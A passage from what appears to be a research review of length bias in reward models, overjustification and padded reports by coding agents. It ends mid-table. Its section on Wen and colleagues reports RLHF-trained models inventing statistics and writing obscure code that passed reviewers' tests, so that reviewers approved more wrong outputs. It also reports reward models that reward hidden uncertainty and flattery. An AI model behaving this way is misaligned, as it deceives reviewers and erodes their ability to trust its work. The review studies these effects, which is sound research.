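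Nobody trained an agent on those choices, and several things could prevent one from learning to display its work. It would have to try doing so often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Its reviewers would also have to keep responding as Buell and Norton's customers did, but those customers used each site only once. Someone who rates hundreds of outputs may learn that long explanations are no more reliable than short ones, or get tired of them. Instructions might matter too, since a few words about talent changed what people inferred from effort in Cho and Schwarz's study.

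To test whether reviewers take the effort shown in agents' reports for quality, an experiment must give them the same runs with short and long reports, and include runs that went well and runs that went badly. It also needs a value for each run from people who inspected everything, and a measure of the time reviewers spend reading. A rise in the ratings of good runs counts as correction, and an excessive rating of a bad run counts as inflation. The reading time measures what the agent gave up to get those ratings.

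Even a clear result would not show where a model's habit of explaining at length comes from. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why models sound surer than they are. One is that people prefer detailed, generally longer explanations, and RLHF trains models to produce them. The other is that a model commits to an answer first and then writes whatever text makes that answer most likely, which could happen without any human approval in training. Experiments on readers can't distinguish between the two, because both would lead to the same written explanations, but comparing models before and after preference training could.

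## Length bias in reward models and trained models

Language models tend to write longer answers after preference training. Some of the increase may come from *length bias*, a preference for longer outputs even when they are no better. The bias can start in the reviewers' choices, grow in the reward model that learns from those choices, and end up in the model that trains on its scores. A long answer isn't always a display of effort, since it may contain more of what the user needs. But researchers can count words exactly and check at each stage of training whether more words bring more reward.

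### How a slight preference grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked length through all three stages, using small Llama models that are now several generations old. It used three datasets of paired answers. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the answer to a technical question with more upvotes on the website Stack Exchange counted as the better one. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in a conversation, with prompts that made one of them worse, so no person had to choose. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

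| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Labelers for the WebGPT data chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance. Yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and the model trained with it wrote more than twice as much as before. The reward model was also not very accurate. It predicted 61.5% of the labelers' choices, while a rule that always picked the longer answer would have predicted 55.7%.

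To find out how a weak length bias became a strong one, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence about each training pair. For most pairs it stayed near zero, meaning that the model had learned almost nothing about why one answer was better. The model was confident mostly about pairs where the longer answer had won. Its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won. Length dominated the scores because it was easier to learn than quality.

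Balancing the data helped in some cases. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, near chance. On Stack, the correlation nearly disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. A model trained with the balanced Stack reward model wrote shorter answers than it had before training and still beat the model trained without balancing in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, however, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so length imbalance in the preference data can't be the only source of the bias.

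The last row of the table comes from sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the rise within bands made up only 2% of the total gain in reward. That estimate is unreliable because training lengthened the answers so much that few bands contained answers from both before and after. When Singhal and colleagues kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was still only 15%.

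They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, one of 156 scores 1, and one of 234 scores 0.5 again. The formula does not measure whether an answer is correct, relevant or readable. For comparison, they also had the untrained model write eight answers and kept the longest. The next table gives the share of comparisons each method won against the starting model's ordinary answers.

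| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on learned preferences. Length bias in the judges, which were language models standing in for people, may explain part of this result but not all of it. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%.

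Singhal and colleagues suspect that a second part of the training objective explains this result. It penalises a model for straying far from its starting point. Filling space with repetition would incur a large penalty, so the model may have learned to add description instead. Without the penalty, the model trained on length won 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. If they are right, some of the added length was worthwhile content, even though the reward ignored content.

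### When a longer answer is overjustification

A preference for length therefore doesn't show whether answers got better, got worse, or only looked better. In an invented example, a short answer is worth 6 points, but the reviewer can't see the reasoning behind it and gives it 4. The table compares three longer answers with this short answer.

| Longer answer | True value | Underestimation | Overestimation | Failure |
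|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 5, judged 5 | 6 → 5 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Overjustification |
| Worth 5, judged 7 | 6 → 5 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 2 | Both |
| Worth 7, judged 7 | 6 → 7 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Neither |

Suppose a short answer is worth 6 but the reviewer rates it too low. A longer answer worth 5 and judged 5 corrects the underestimate, but the added explanation makes it worse for the reader. If the longer answer is worth 5 but judged 7, it is both worse for the reader and overrated. If it is worth 7, it is just a better answer. If the reviewer had correctly judged the short answer at 6, a longer answer worth 5 and judged 7 would be deceptive inflation alone, because there was no low estimate to correct.

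The reviewer's votes don't distinguish all of these cases. With $\beta=1$, an answer judged 7 beats the short answer judged 4 in about 95% of comparisons, whether it is really worth 5 or 7. Singhal and colleagues measured how reward and simulated preference, which correspond to apparent performance, rose with length. They didn't separately measure what the answers were worth, so their results don't show which row of the table applies.

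Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate useful length from empty length when language models judge answers in place of people. They distinguished two things the judge responds to, how desirable an answer is and how much information it carries. One of their prompts asks for thorough detail, and others ask for toxic, inconsistent, biased or illogical answers. An answer can thus be full of information and still be undesirable. On this account, length bias is more than an accidental association with word count, because longer answers often carry more information. A judge that rewards that information may be right to do so, if the user wanted it and it is true.

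A simpler test is to rewrite an answer at greater length without adding information and see whether the judge's score rises. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes this method and points out that rewriting may also change the answer's fluency or style. Comparing several of a model's original answers avoids the rewriting, but then it is hard to ensure that the long and short ones are equally good. The survey also describes a related bias towards concrete detail, such as citations, figures and technical terms, whether or not the details are correct. These details look like information, so a judge that has learned to ignore padding might still reward them.

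### Newer reward models can penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied the rewriting test to five reward models. One was a DeBERTa model that the OpenAssistant project published in 2023. The other four were close to the state of the art, and their developers had chosen training data to avoid a preference for long answers.

The test used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, where an answer's correctness doesn't depend on its length. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation and context, which raised their average to 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with both versions of the correct one. If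 length made no difference, the reward model would prefer the correct solution equally often in both cases.

| Reward model | Picked the concise correct solution | Picked the verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer solutions. When the solutions were of similar length, it did no better than chance, so its 83.7% accuracy probably reflects the number of words rather than the maths. The other four models are biased towards shorter solutions. Making a correct solution longer lowered their accuracy by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points, because they more often gave a higher score to a shorter solution that was wrong.

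There is nothing wrong with marking down 477 words on a school maths problem. A padded correct solution might well be worth less than a concise one. But it is hard to see why it should be worth less than a wrong answer, and that is the error Fein and colleagues were measuring. (A small model that rewrites a solution at length may also introduce mistakes, in which case part of the penalty would be fair.)

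The newer reward models do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four newer models. These answers also differ in quality, so the correlation may partly reflect longer answers being better. Among 64 answers to the same maths problem, the average correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models.

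An agent trained on DeBERTa's scores would have a strong incentive to write out more working than anyone needs. On these maths problems, an agent trained on the newer reward models' scores would have an incentive to keep its working short, and perhaps to leave out steps that a reader would want. The evidence that reward models generally favour length, which looked strong in 2023, therefore doesn't apply to every current reward model. The direction of the bias has to be checked for each reward model and kind of task.

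### Taking length out of the score

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and a final step turns that list into a score. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, changes the list just before the final step.

1. They run verbose and concise correct solutions through the reward model and record the list for each.
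2. They average the lists for the verbose solutions and subtract the average for the concise ones. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity.
3. For every new answer, they remove the part of its list $h$ that lies along that direction:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. For length it is 1, which removes all of it. As an invented example, suppose each list has only two numbers, and the first tracks verbosity. A verbose solution has the list (3, 4), and a concise one has (1, 4). If the final step adds half the first number to the second, the scores are 5.5 and 4.5. Setting the first number to zero gives both solutions a score of 4.

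This works only if a single direction captures most of the reward model's information about length. To check, Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the lists to tell verbose solutions from concise ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.84 and 1.00. After they removed one direction and retrained it, it scored between 0.51 and 0.77. The 0.77 came from the smallest Skywork model, which apparently stores length in more than one direction.

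| Reward model | Concise correct solution, after correction | Verbose correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The gap narrowed for all five models, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Removing DeBERTa's length bias did not teach it to recognise correct solutions. It now picks the right one slightly less than half the time at either length.

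The correction did little harm elsewhere, with average accuracy on RewardBench2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. The newer reward models penalize length, so correcting them means giving more credit to long answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation between length and score on RewardBench2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Someone who used that correlation to measure length bias would conclude that the correction had made the bias worse.

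Fein and colleagues make a similar point about a correction by Huang and co-authors, which adjusts scores using the overall relationship between length and reward. The correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to many prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was 0.12 with the correction and 0.10 without it. Mechanistic reward shaping reduced this within-prompt figure to 0.04. The within-prompt comparison matters more for training, where an agent's attempts at the same task compete with each other.

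Fein and colleagues tested whether the correction leads to better answers by having each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems. The average share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four hardly changed. For open-ended prompts, they built the direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. After an adjustment for length, judges preferred the corrected choices for four of the five reward models and the original choices for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The researchers didn't train a model on the corrected scores, so the experiments don't show whether training would produce a less wordy model or one that had found another way to raise its score.

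The same five reward models had other biases, including one against expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models more often scored a confident wrong answer above it, and their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Training on such scores rewards a model for hiding its doubts, which can make reviewers overestimate its work. Removing a direction for expressed uncertainty brought the average penalty close to zero. It also made the reward models' preferences more sensible, as they tended to favour hedging on questions they got wrong and direct answers on questions they got right.

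Flattery was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. The researchers found two smaller biases, towards the position of an answer in a list and towards the writing styles of particular language models. They could partly correct the first, but they describe the second as too complex for this method. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, and length may be harder to separate from quality without an answer key.

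### Approval without better answers

A reward model's biases might matter less if people noticed the results and rejected them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. They describe Singhal and colleagues' Stack result, by contrast, as long, lower-quality answers that exploit the reward model without misleading anyone. That description goes further than Singhal and colleagues' paper, in which simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers.

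In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each argument against the passage. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. Each task used 250 questions, and the reviewers didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

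The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

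| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' correctness barely changed, but reviewers approved more outputs, and most of the additional ones were wrong. The reviewers hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

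The question-answering model had learned to give more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. One reviewer cited the model's made-up economic statistics as a reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The programs came to have fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which is almost the reverse of showing one's work. Reviewers therefore found them harder to read and relied on running tests. One program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

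As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness. Correctness then rose, and the rate at which reviewers approved wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the harm. The question-answering results are more limited evidence because the paper's list of training inputs includes the question and answer options but no passage. If the model never saw the passage, it had little opportunity to become more accurate and could mainly learn to be more persuasive. The programming task doesn't have this problem.

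### Did underestimation fall as well?

Lang pointed out that if a model looks better while its accuracy stays the same, we should expect false positives (overestimates) to rise, false negatives (underestimates) to fall, or both. He noted that Wen and colleagues found a rise in false positives but did not show a fall in false negatives. He expected that repeating the study with more models and a wider range of tasks would show that fall.

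Their four measures don't include a rate of false negatives, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate. Let $FP$ be the share of all outputs that reviewers wrongly approve, and $FN$ the share they wrongly reject. Then

$$\text{error rate}=FP+FN,\qquad \text{approval}-\text{correctness}=FP-FN.$$

Subtracting one from the other and looking at changes gives

$$\Delta FN=\frac{\Delta\,\text{error rate}-\Delta\,\text{approval}+\Delta\,\text{correctness}}{2}$$

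If correctness stayed exactly the same, the estimates are as follows.

| Setting | Change in $FP$ | Change in $FN$ |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +10.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Questions, general reward | +8.4 points | −1.0 point |
| Programming | +14.4 points | about 0 |

So false negatives fell in only one of the three settings, by about a point. Even that drop would disappear if correctness had risen by two points. With 250 questions per task, a difference this small could easily be chance. Compared with the models they started from, these models therefore show deceptive inflation but little sign of overjustification, which would also require true performance to fall.

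The control offers a more promising comparison. This question-answering model was trained on correctness and was right more often, but its training didn't reward better explanations. Reviewers often found its explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which the study counts as disapproval. When the answer was correct, this underestimated the model's performance. The model trained on approval had lower true performance than the control, and its more convincing arguments may also have reduced underestimation. If so, it would meet the definition of overjustification as well as deceptive inflation. Wen and colleagues' published rates don't settle this, but counting each model's correct answers that reviewers rejected would.

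*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compares models before and after RLHF, on other subjects. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by about 4% each. Empty rhetoric is close to padding. But these figures don't test Lang's prediction about false negatives, because they measure how often misleading language appeared rather than how often evaluators undervalued a good answer.

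## Extra checks and padded reports from deployed agents

Besides changing code, coding agents often write tests that nobody requested, recheck answers they have already reached, and attach long descriptions of what they did. These extras can look like displays of effort, but each can also have an ordinary use. Researchers have measured how much computing, delay and reading time several of these habits add. They know much less about whether the habits developed because reviewers approved of them.

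### Tests that coding agents write

A test is a short program that runs part of the code to check that it behaves correctly. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how six strong models from late 2025 used tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues in open-source Python projects. Each model worked through a command line, and an issue counted as solved if the model's fix passed the benchmark's own tests. The prompt advised the model to test edge cases and left the rest to its judgement.

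| Model | Issues on which it wrote a new test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet the share of issues it solved was within three percentage points of the best model's. The three models that most often wrote tests solved the fewest issues. But the models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5.2 could still run a project's existing tests. Chen and colleagues therefore reran four of the models on the same issues with changed prompts, telling two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

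| Model | New instruction | Issues solved, out of 500 | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

No change in the number of issues solved was statistically significant, nor were Gemini's changes in token use. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

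Kimi's tests used half its input tokens, but they may have helped it solve more issues. Based on these results, the share of issues it solved without the tests could plausibly fall by as much as 6.4 percentage points or rise by as much as 1.2. If the observed difference is real, the original prompt led Kimi to solve 13 more issues for about 164 million more input tokens. That is 12.6 million per additional issue, compared with 0.67 million for an average attempt. Whoever pays for those tokens may find them worthwhile for a fault that is losing them customers, but not for a misaligned button.

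It is hard to tell from DeepSeek's results whether writing tests helped it solve issues. On the 373 issues where it stopped writing tests as instructed, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed, which hints that the tests had helped. But on the 54 issues where it wrote no test file in either run, it solved 11 that it had failed before and failed 3 that it had solved, so something other than tests was also changing the results. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per issue, and some of the original runs used a different software version or provider.

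The contents of the test files suggest that the agents used them partly to find things out. A test can contain assertions, which fail if a condition doesn't hold, or it can print values for the agent to read. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions per solved issue, and prints outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough tests to compare. Assertions would be more useful to someone who wanted proof that the fix worked. Chen and colleagues didn't trace whether the printed values changed what the agent did next, so some of the prints may have had no effect either.

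Nobody reviewed the work in that benchmark. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that included changes to a test file rose from 31% to 52% during 2025. If tests persuaded reviewers, we might expect pull requests with tests to be merged more often.

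In the sample that *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined, maintainers or users merged agents' pull requests less often when they included test changes. Among those that changed the code itself, they merged 62% of the 2,176 with test changes and 77% of the 2,211 without. The tests may not have caused the lower merge rate, because agents may add them to larger or riskier changes, but these figures give no sign that adding tests makes approval more likely.

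*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make programs faster and found no association between including a test and getting merged. More than a third of these fixes changed tests, but only one in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the original, slower code. Such a test can show that the fix broke nothing, but not that it made the program faster. A reviewer who took it as evidence of a speedup could overestimate the work, which would be a step towards deceptive inflation.

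### Going over an answer again

Reasoning models write out their working before they give a final answer, and they often keep working after they first reach an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what this extra work achieved in eight such models on five sets of maths problems. The study used a language model to mark each place an answer appeared in the working, and counted everything after the first answer as reflection. In a sample of 100 solutions, people judged that 94% of the marked answers were correctly identified.

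More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, so a model used 20% to 92% more tokens than it needed to reach its first answer. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points as a result. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A check that confirms the answer isn't necessarily wasted, since nobody knows beforehand which check will find a mistake. Reflection adds between 14 and 35 correct answers per 1,000 problems. Kang and colleagues also tried stopping the models once further reflection seemed unlikely to help, which cut token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. That loss is about as large as the gain from reflection, so not all of the skipped checks were redundant.

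These checks add to the token bill and delay the answer. A user who watches a model confirm its answer four times may well trust it more, but this experiment didn't test that because it had no reviewers.

### Descriptions of proposed changes

An agent usually submits a pull request with a description of the change. Lang and colleagues' model leaves out such reports by an agent on its own work, unless they count as part of the environment's state. Several research groups have studied these descriptions using AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared the agents' writing habits with the outcomes of 33,596 pull requests.

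| Agent | Typical description | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Few headings and lists | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with blocks of code | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

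The two agents that wrote the longest descriptions ranked third and last in the share of their changes that were merged. Watanabe and colleagues associate structured descriptions with quicker responses, but that link rests largely on Codex, which also made smaller changes. With only five agents, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a description's style from the effects of the agent's other traits. The researchers warn that simpler changes or better code could explain the pattern.

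Codex's median of 0.02 hours is a little over a minute, hardly enough time for a reviewer to read the description, let alone the code. The median is this short partly because the person who submits an agent's pull request often merges it too. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests were merged by the account that submitted them, compared with 57.6% of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human review for 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. A merge therefore often doesn't mean that an independent reviewer read the report and liked it.

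Studies that try to predict whether pull requests will be merged disagree about how much the description matters. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used only what a maintainer could see when the pull request arrived. Description length and title length were among the most useful predictors. The researchers caution that these features help predict merging but don't explain why reviewers accept a change, and they didn't report whether longer descriptions raised or lowered the chance of merging.

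Their predictions were also weak. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, their best model would rank the merged one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its overall score was 0.958, but a rule that predicts every pull request will be merged scores 0.957, because people merged nearly 92% of them. The amount of discussion and the time to merge depended more on the size of the change than on the text.

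When Yoshioka and colleagues removed the description features from their statistical model, its explanatory power for agents' pull requests fell by only about 0.4%. Removing facts about the submitter, including whether the same person did the merging, reduced it by 76%. The length of a description may help with prediction when you don't know who will merge the pull request, but it adds little once you do.

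A description's content may matter more than its length. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests, not specifically ones by agents, for eight elements that writing guides recommend. Developers valued statements of purpose and explanations of the code, but the best predictor of acceptance was whether the author said what kind of feedback they wanted. People were also more likely to write descriptions for complex changes. A long description can therefore mean that the change needed one, and counting its words won't show whether it was padded.

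The accuracy of pull request descriptions also matters. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that agents write these descriptions automatically, so ones that don't match the code could mislead reviewers on a large scale.

### The reader's time

Padded reports take up reviewers' time, which is becoming scarcer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests using AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

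| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People didn't do less reviewing in total, because the number of pull requests had tripled, and 21% of the new total is about two thirds more than 39% of the old one. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and mostly coped by approving more of them without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size, author and month.

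He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so lighter review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. These measures would miss slower harm, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The researchers also didn't examine descriptions or added tests, so they can't say how much of the delay came from having more to read.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, recruited partly from projects that already received agents' pull requests. Almost 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Most didn't reject AI-authored work on principle, but they wanted a limited change with a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer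 questions and maintain the code.

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to the reviewer when those things are missing. A pull request can have a polished description and generated tests and still leave the reviewer to find out whether the change suits the project, so the reviewer spends the time that the contributor saved. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis by Baltes and co-authors of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about "AI slop", in which the burden of review was one of three main themes.

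Hora and Robbes, in research the survey also cites, found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance and 74% required a human to be involved.

Spence's model helps to explain why reviewers ask for a person to be involved. A thorough description used to take more effort for a contributor who didn't understand the change, so it was some evidence of understanding. An agent can write one just as easily for a careless contributor as for a careful one, so reviewers in the survey looked for signs that are harder to generate. When judging newcomers, they gave more weight to participation in the current review than to reputation alone.

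When reviewers are short of time, agents could learn to pad their reports either less or more. A reviewer with twice the workload may reject a long report out of irritation, and an agent trained on those decisions would learn to write less. The same reviewer may instead glance at the headings and the list of passing tests and approve the change, which would reward the agent for displaying effort even though nobody read the full report. If an automated reviewer makes the decision, its own length bias may determine which habit the agent learns.

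### Other causes of the same habits

Agents could have picked up all these habits without any reviewer rewarding the display of effort, for example by imitation. Language models learn from human code, which comes with tests and descriptions, and often from the output of other models. Four of the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied had learned from other models' reasoning, and these four also went over their answers repeatedly.

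Kang and colleagues tested this kind of learning directly. They took correct solutions in which a model had reached the answer many times and cut them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two smaller models on each version, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on solutions with six answers wrote longer solutions and were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on solutions with one.

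Of that improvement, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often, and only about 0.3 points came from the additional reflection. A developer who chose training data by accuracy alone would therefore choose the repetitive solutions and get a model that repeats itself as a by-product.

Training on test results could have a similar effect. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward for reaching the correct answer, which a program can check. Suppose re-checking raises a model's success rate from 70% to 72%, a correct answer is worth $1 to the user, and the additional tokens cost 3 cents per problem. The extra correct answers are then worth an average of 2 cents per problem, which is less than the tokens cost. If the reward ignores the price of tokens, training will favour re-checking anyway. This isn't overjustification in the ordinary sense, because the reward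 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

Instructions also affect how often models write tests. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of issues under the original prompt and on nearly all of them when Chen and colleagues asked it to. But instructions can't explain why the rate ranged from 2.4% to 98.6% across models given the same original prompt. They don't fully override the habit either, since Kimi still wrote test files on 30% of issues after being told not to. The difference between models must come from something in how developers built or trained them, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

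The simplest explanation is that the checks are useful. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to help resolve software issues. A set of tests counted as correct if it reproduced the original fault, passed once the known fix was applied, and didn't wrongly report that something else had broken. The average share that met this standard ranged from 23% to 46%, compared with 13% for a simpler method. The system's developers report that even imperfect tests substantially improved its results, so an agent can have good reason to write a test that looks poor to a reviewer.

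To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would have to train the same agent twice from the same starting point, once with reviewers who see its checks and reports and once with reviewers who see only the finished change. None of the studies above did this. Chen and colleagues varied the instructions, Kang and colleagues varied the training text, and the studies of pull requests compared finished products that differ in almost every respect.

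If imitation or the prompt produced the additional checks, both versions of the agent should run about the same number. Checks that improve the finished change should also survive in both, because reviewers who see only the result would still reward it. Hiding the checks should reduce only those that are rewarded for being seen. The clearest evidence of overjustification would be an agent that ran more checks when reviewers could see them, caught no more faults with them, and took longer to deliver the same code.

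Hiding the checks would also give reviewers less information, so the second agent might learn less from their votes about writing good code. The researchers would need to score both agents' finished changes independently. Otherwise, they could mistake the benefit of better feedback for a benefit of the checks themselves.

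## Tests of remedies

The easiest response to an agent that pads its work is to score long outputs lower. In experiments this shortens them, but the agent may then exploit another weakness in the score. Developers could also correct for what reviewers believe, let reviewers see more, or judge the result separately from the report. The evidence for these last three approaches comes mostly from small simulations and worked examples.

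### Penalising length

The obvious penalty subtracts a little reward for every token. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object that a model can then earn reward by being brief, however badly it does the task. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. During training the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward for each answer becomes

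$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here is an invented group of three answers with an average length of 800 tokens and $\alpha=0.33$, the value Li and colleagues used.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Original reward | After subtracting 1 point per 1,000 tokens | After rescaling |
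|---|---|---|---|---|
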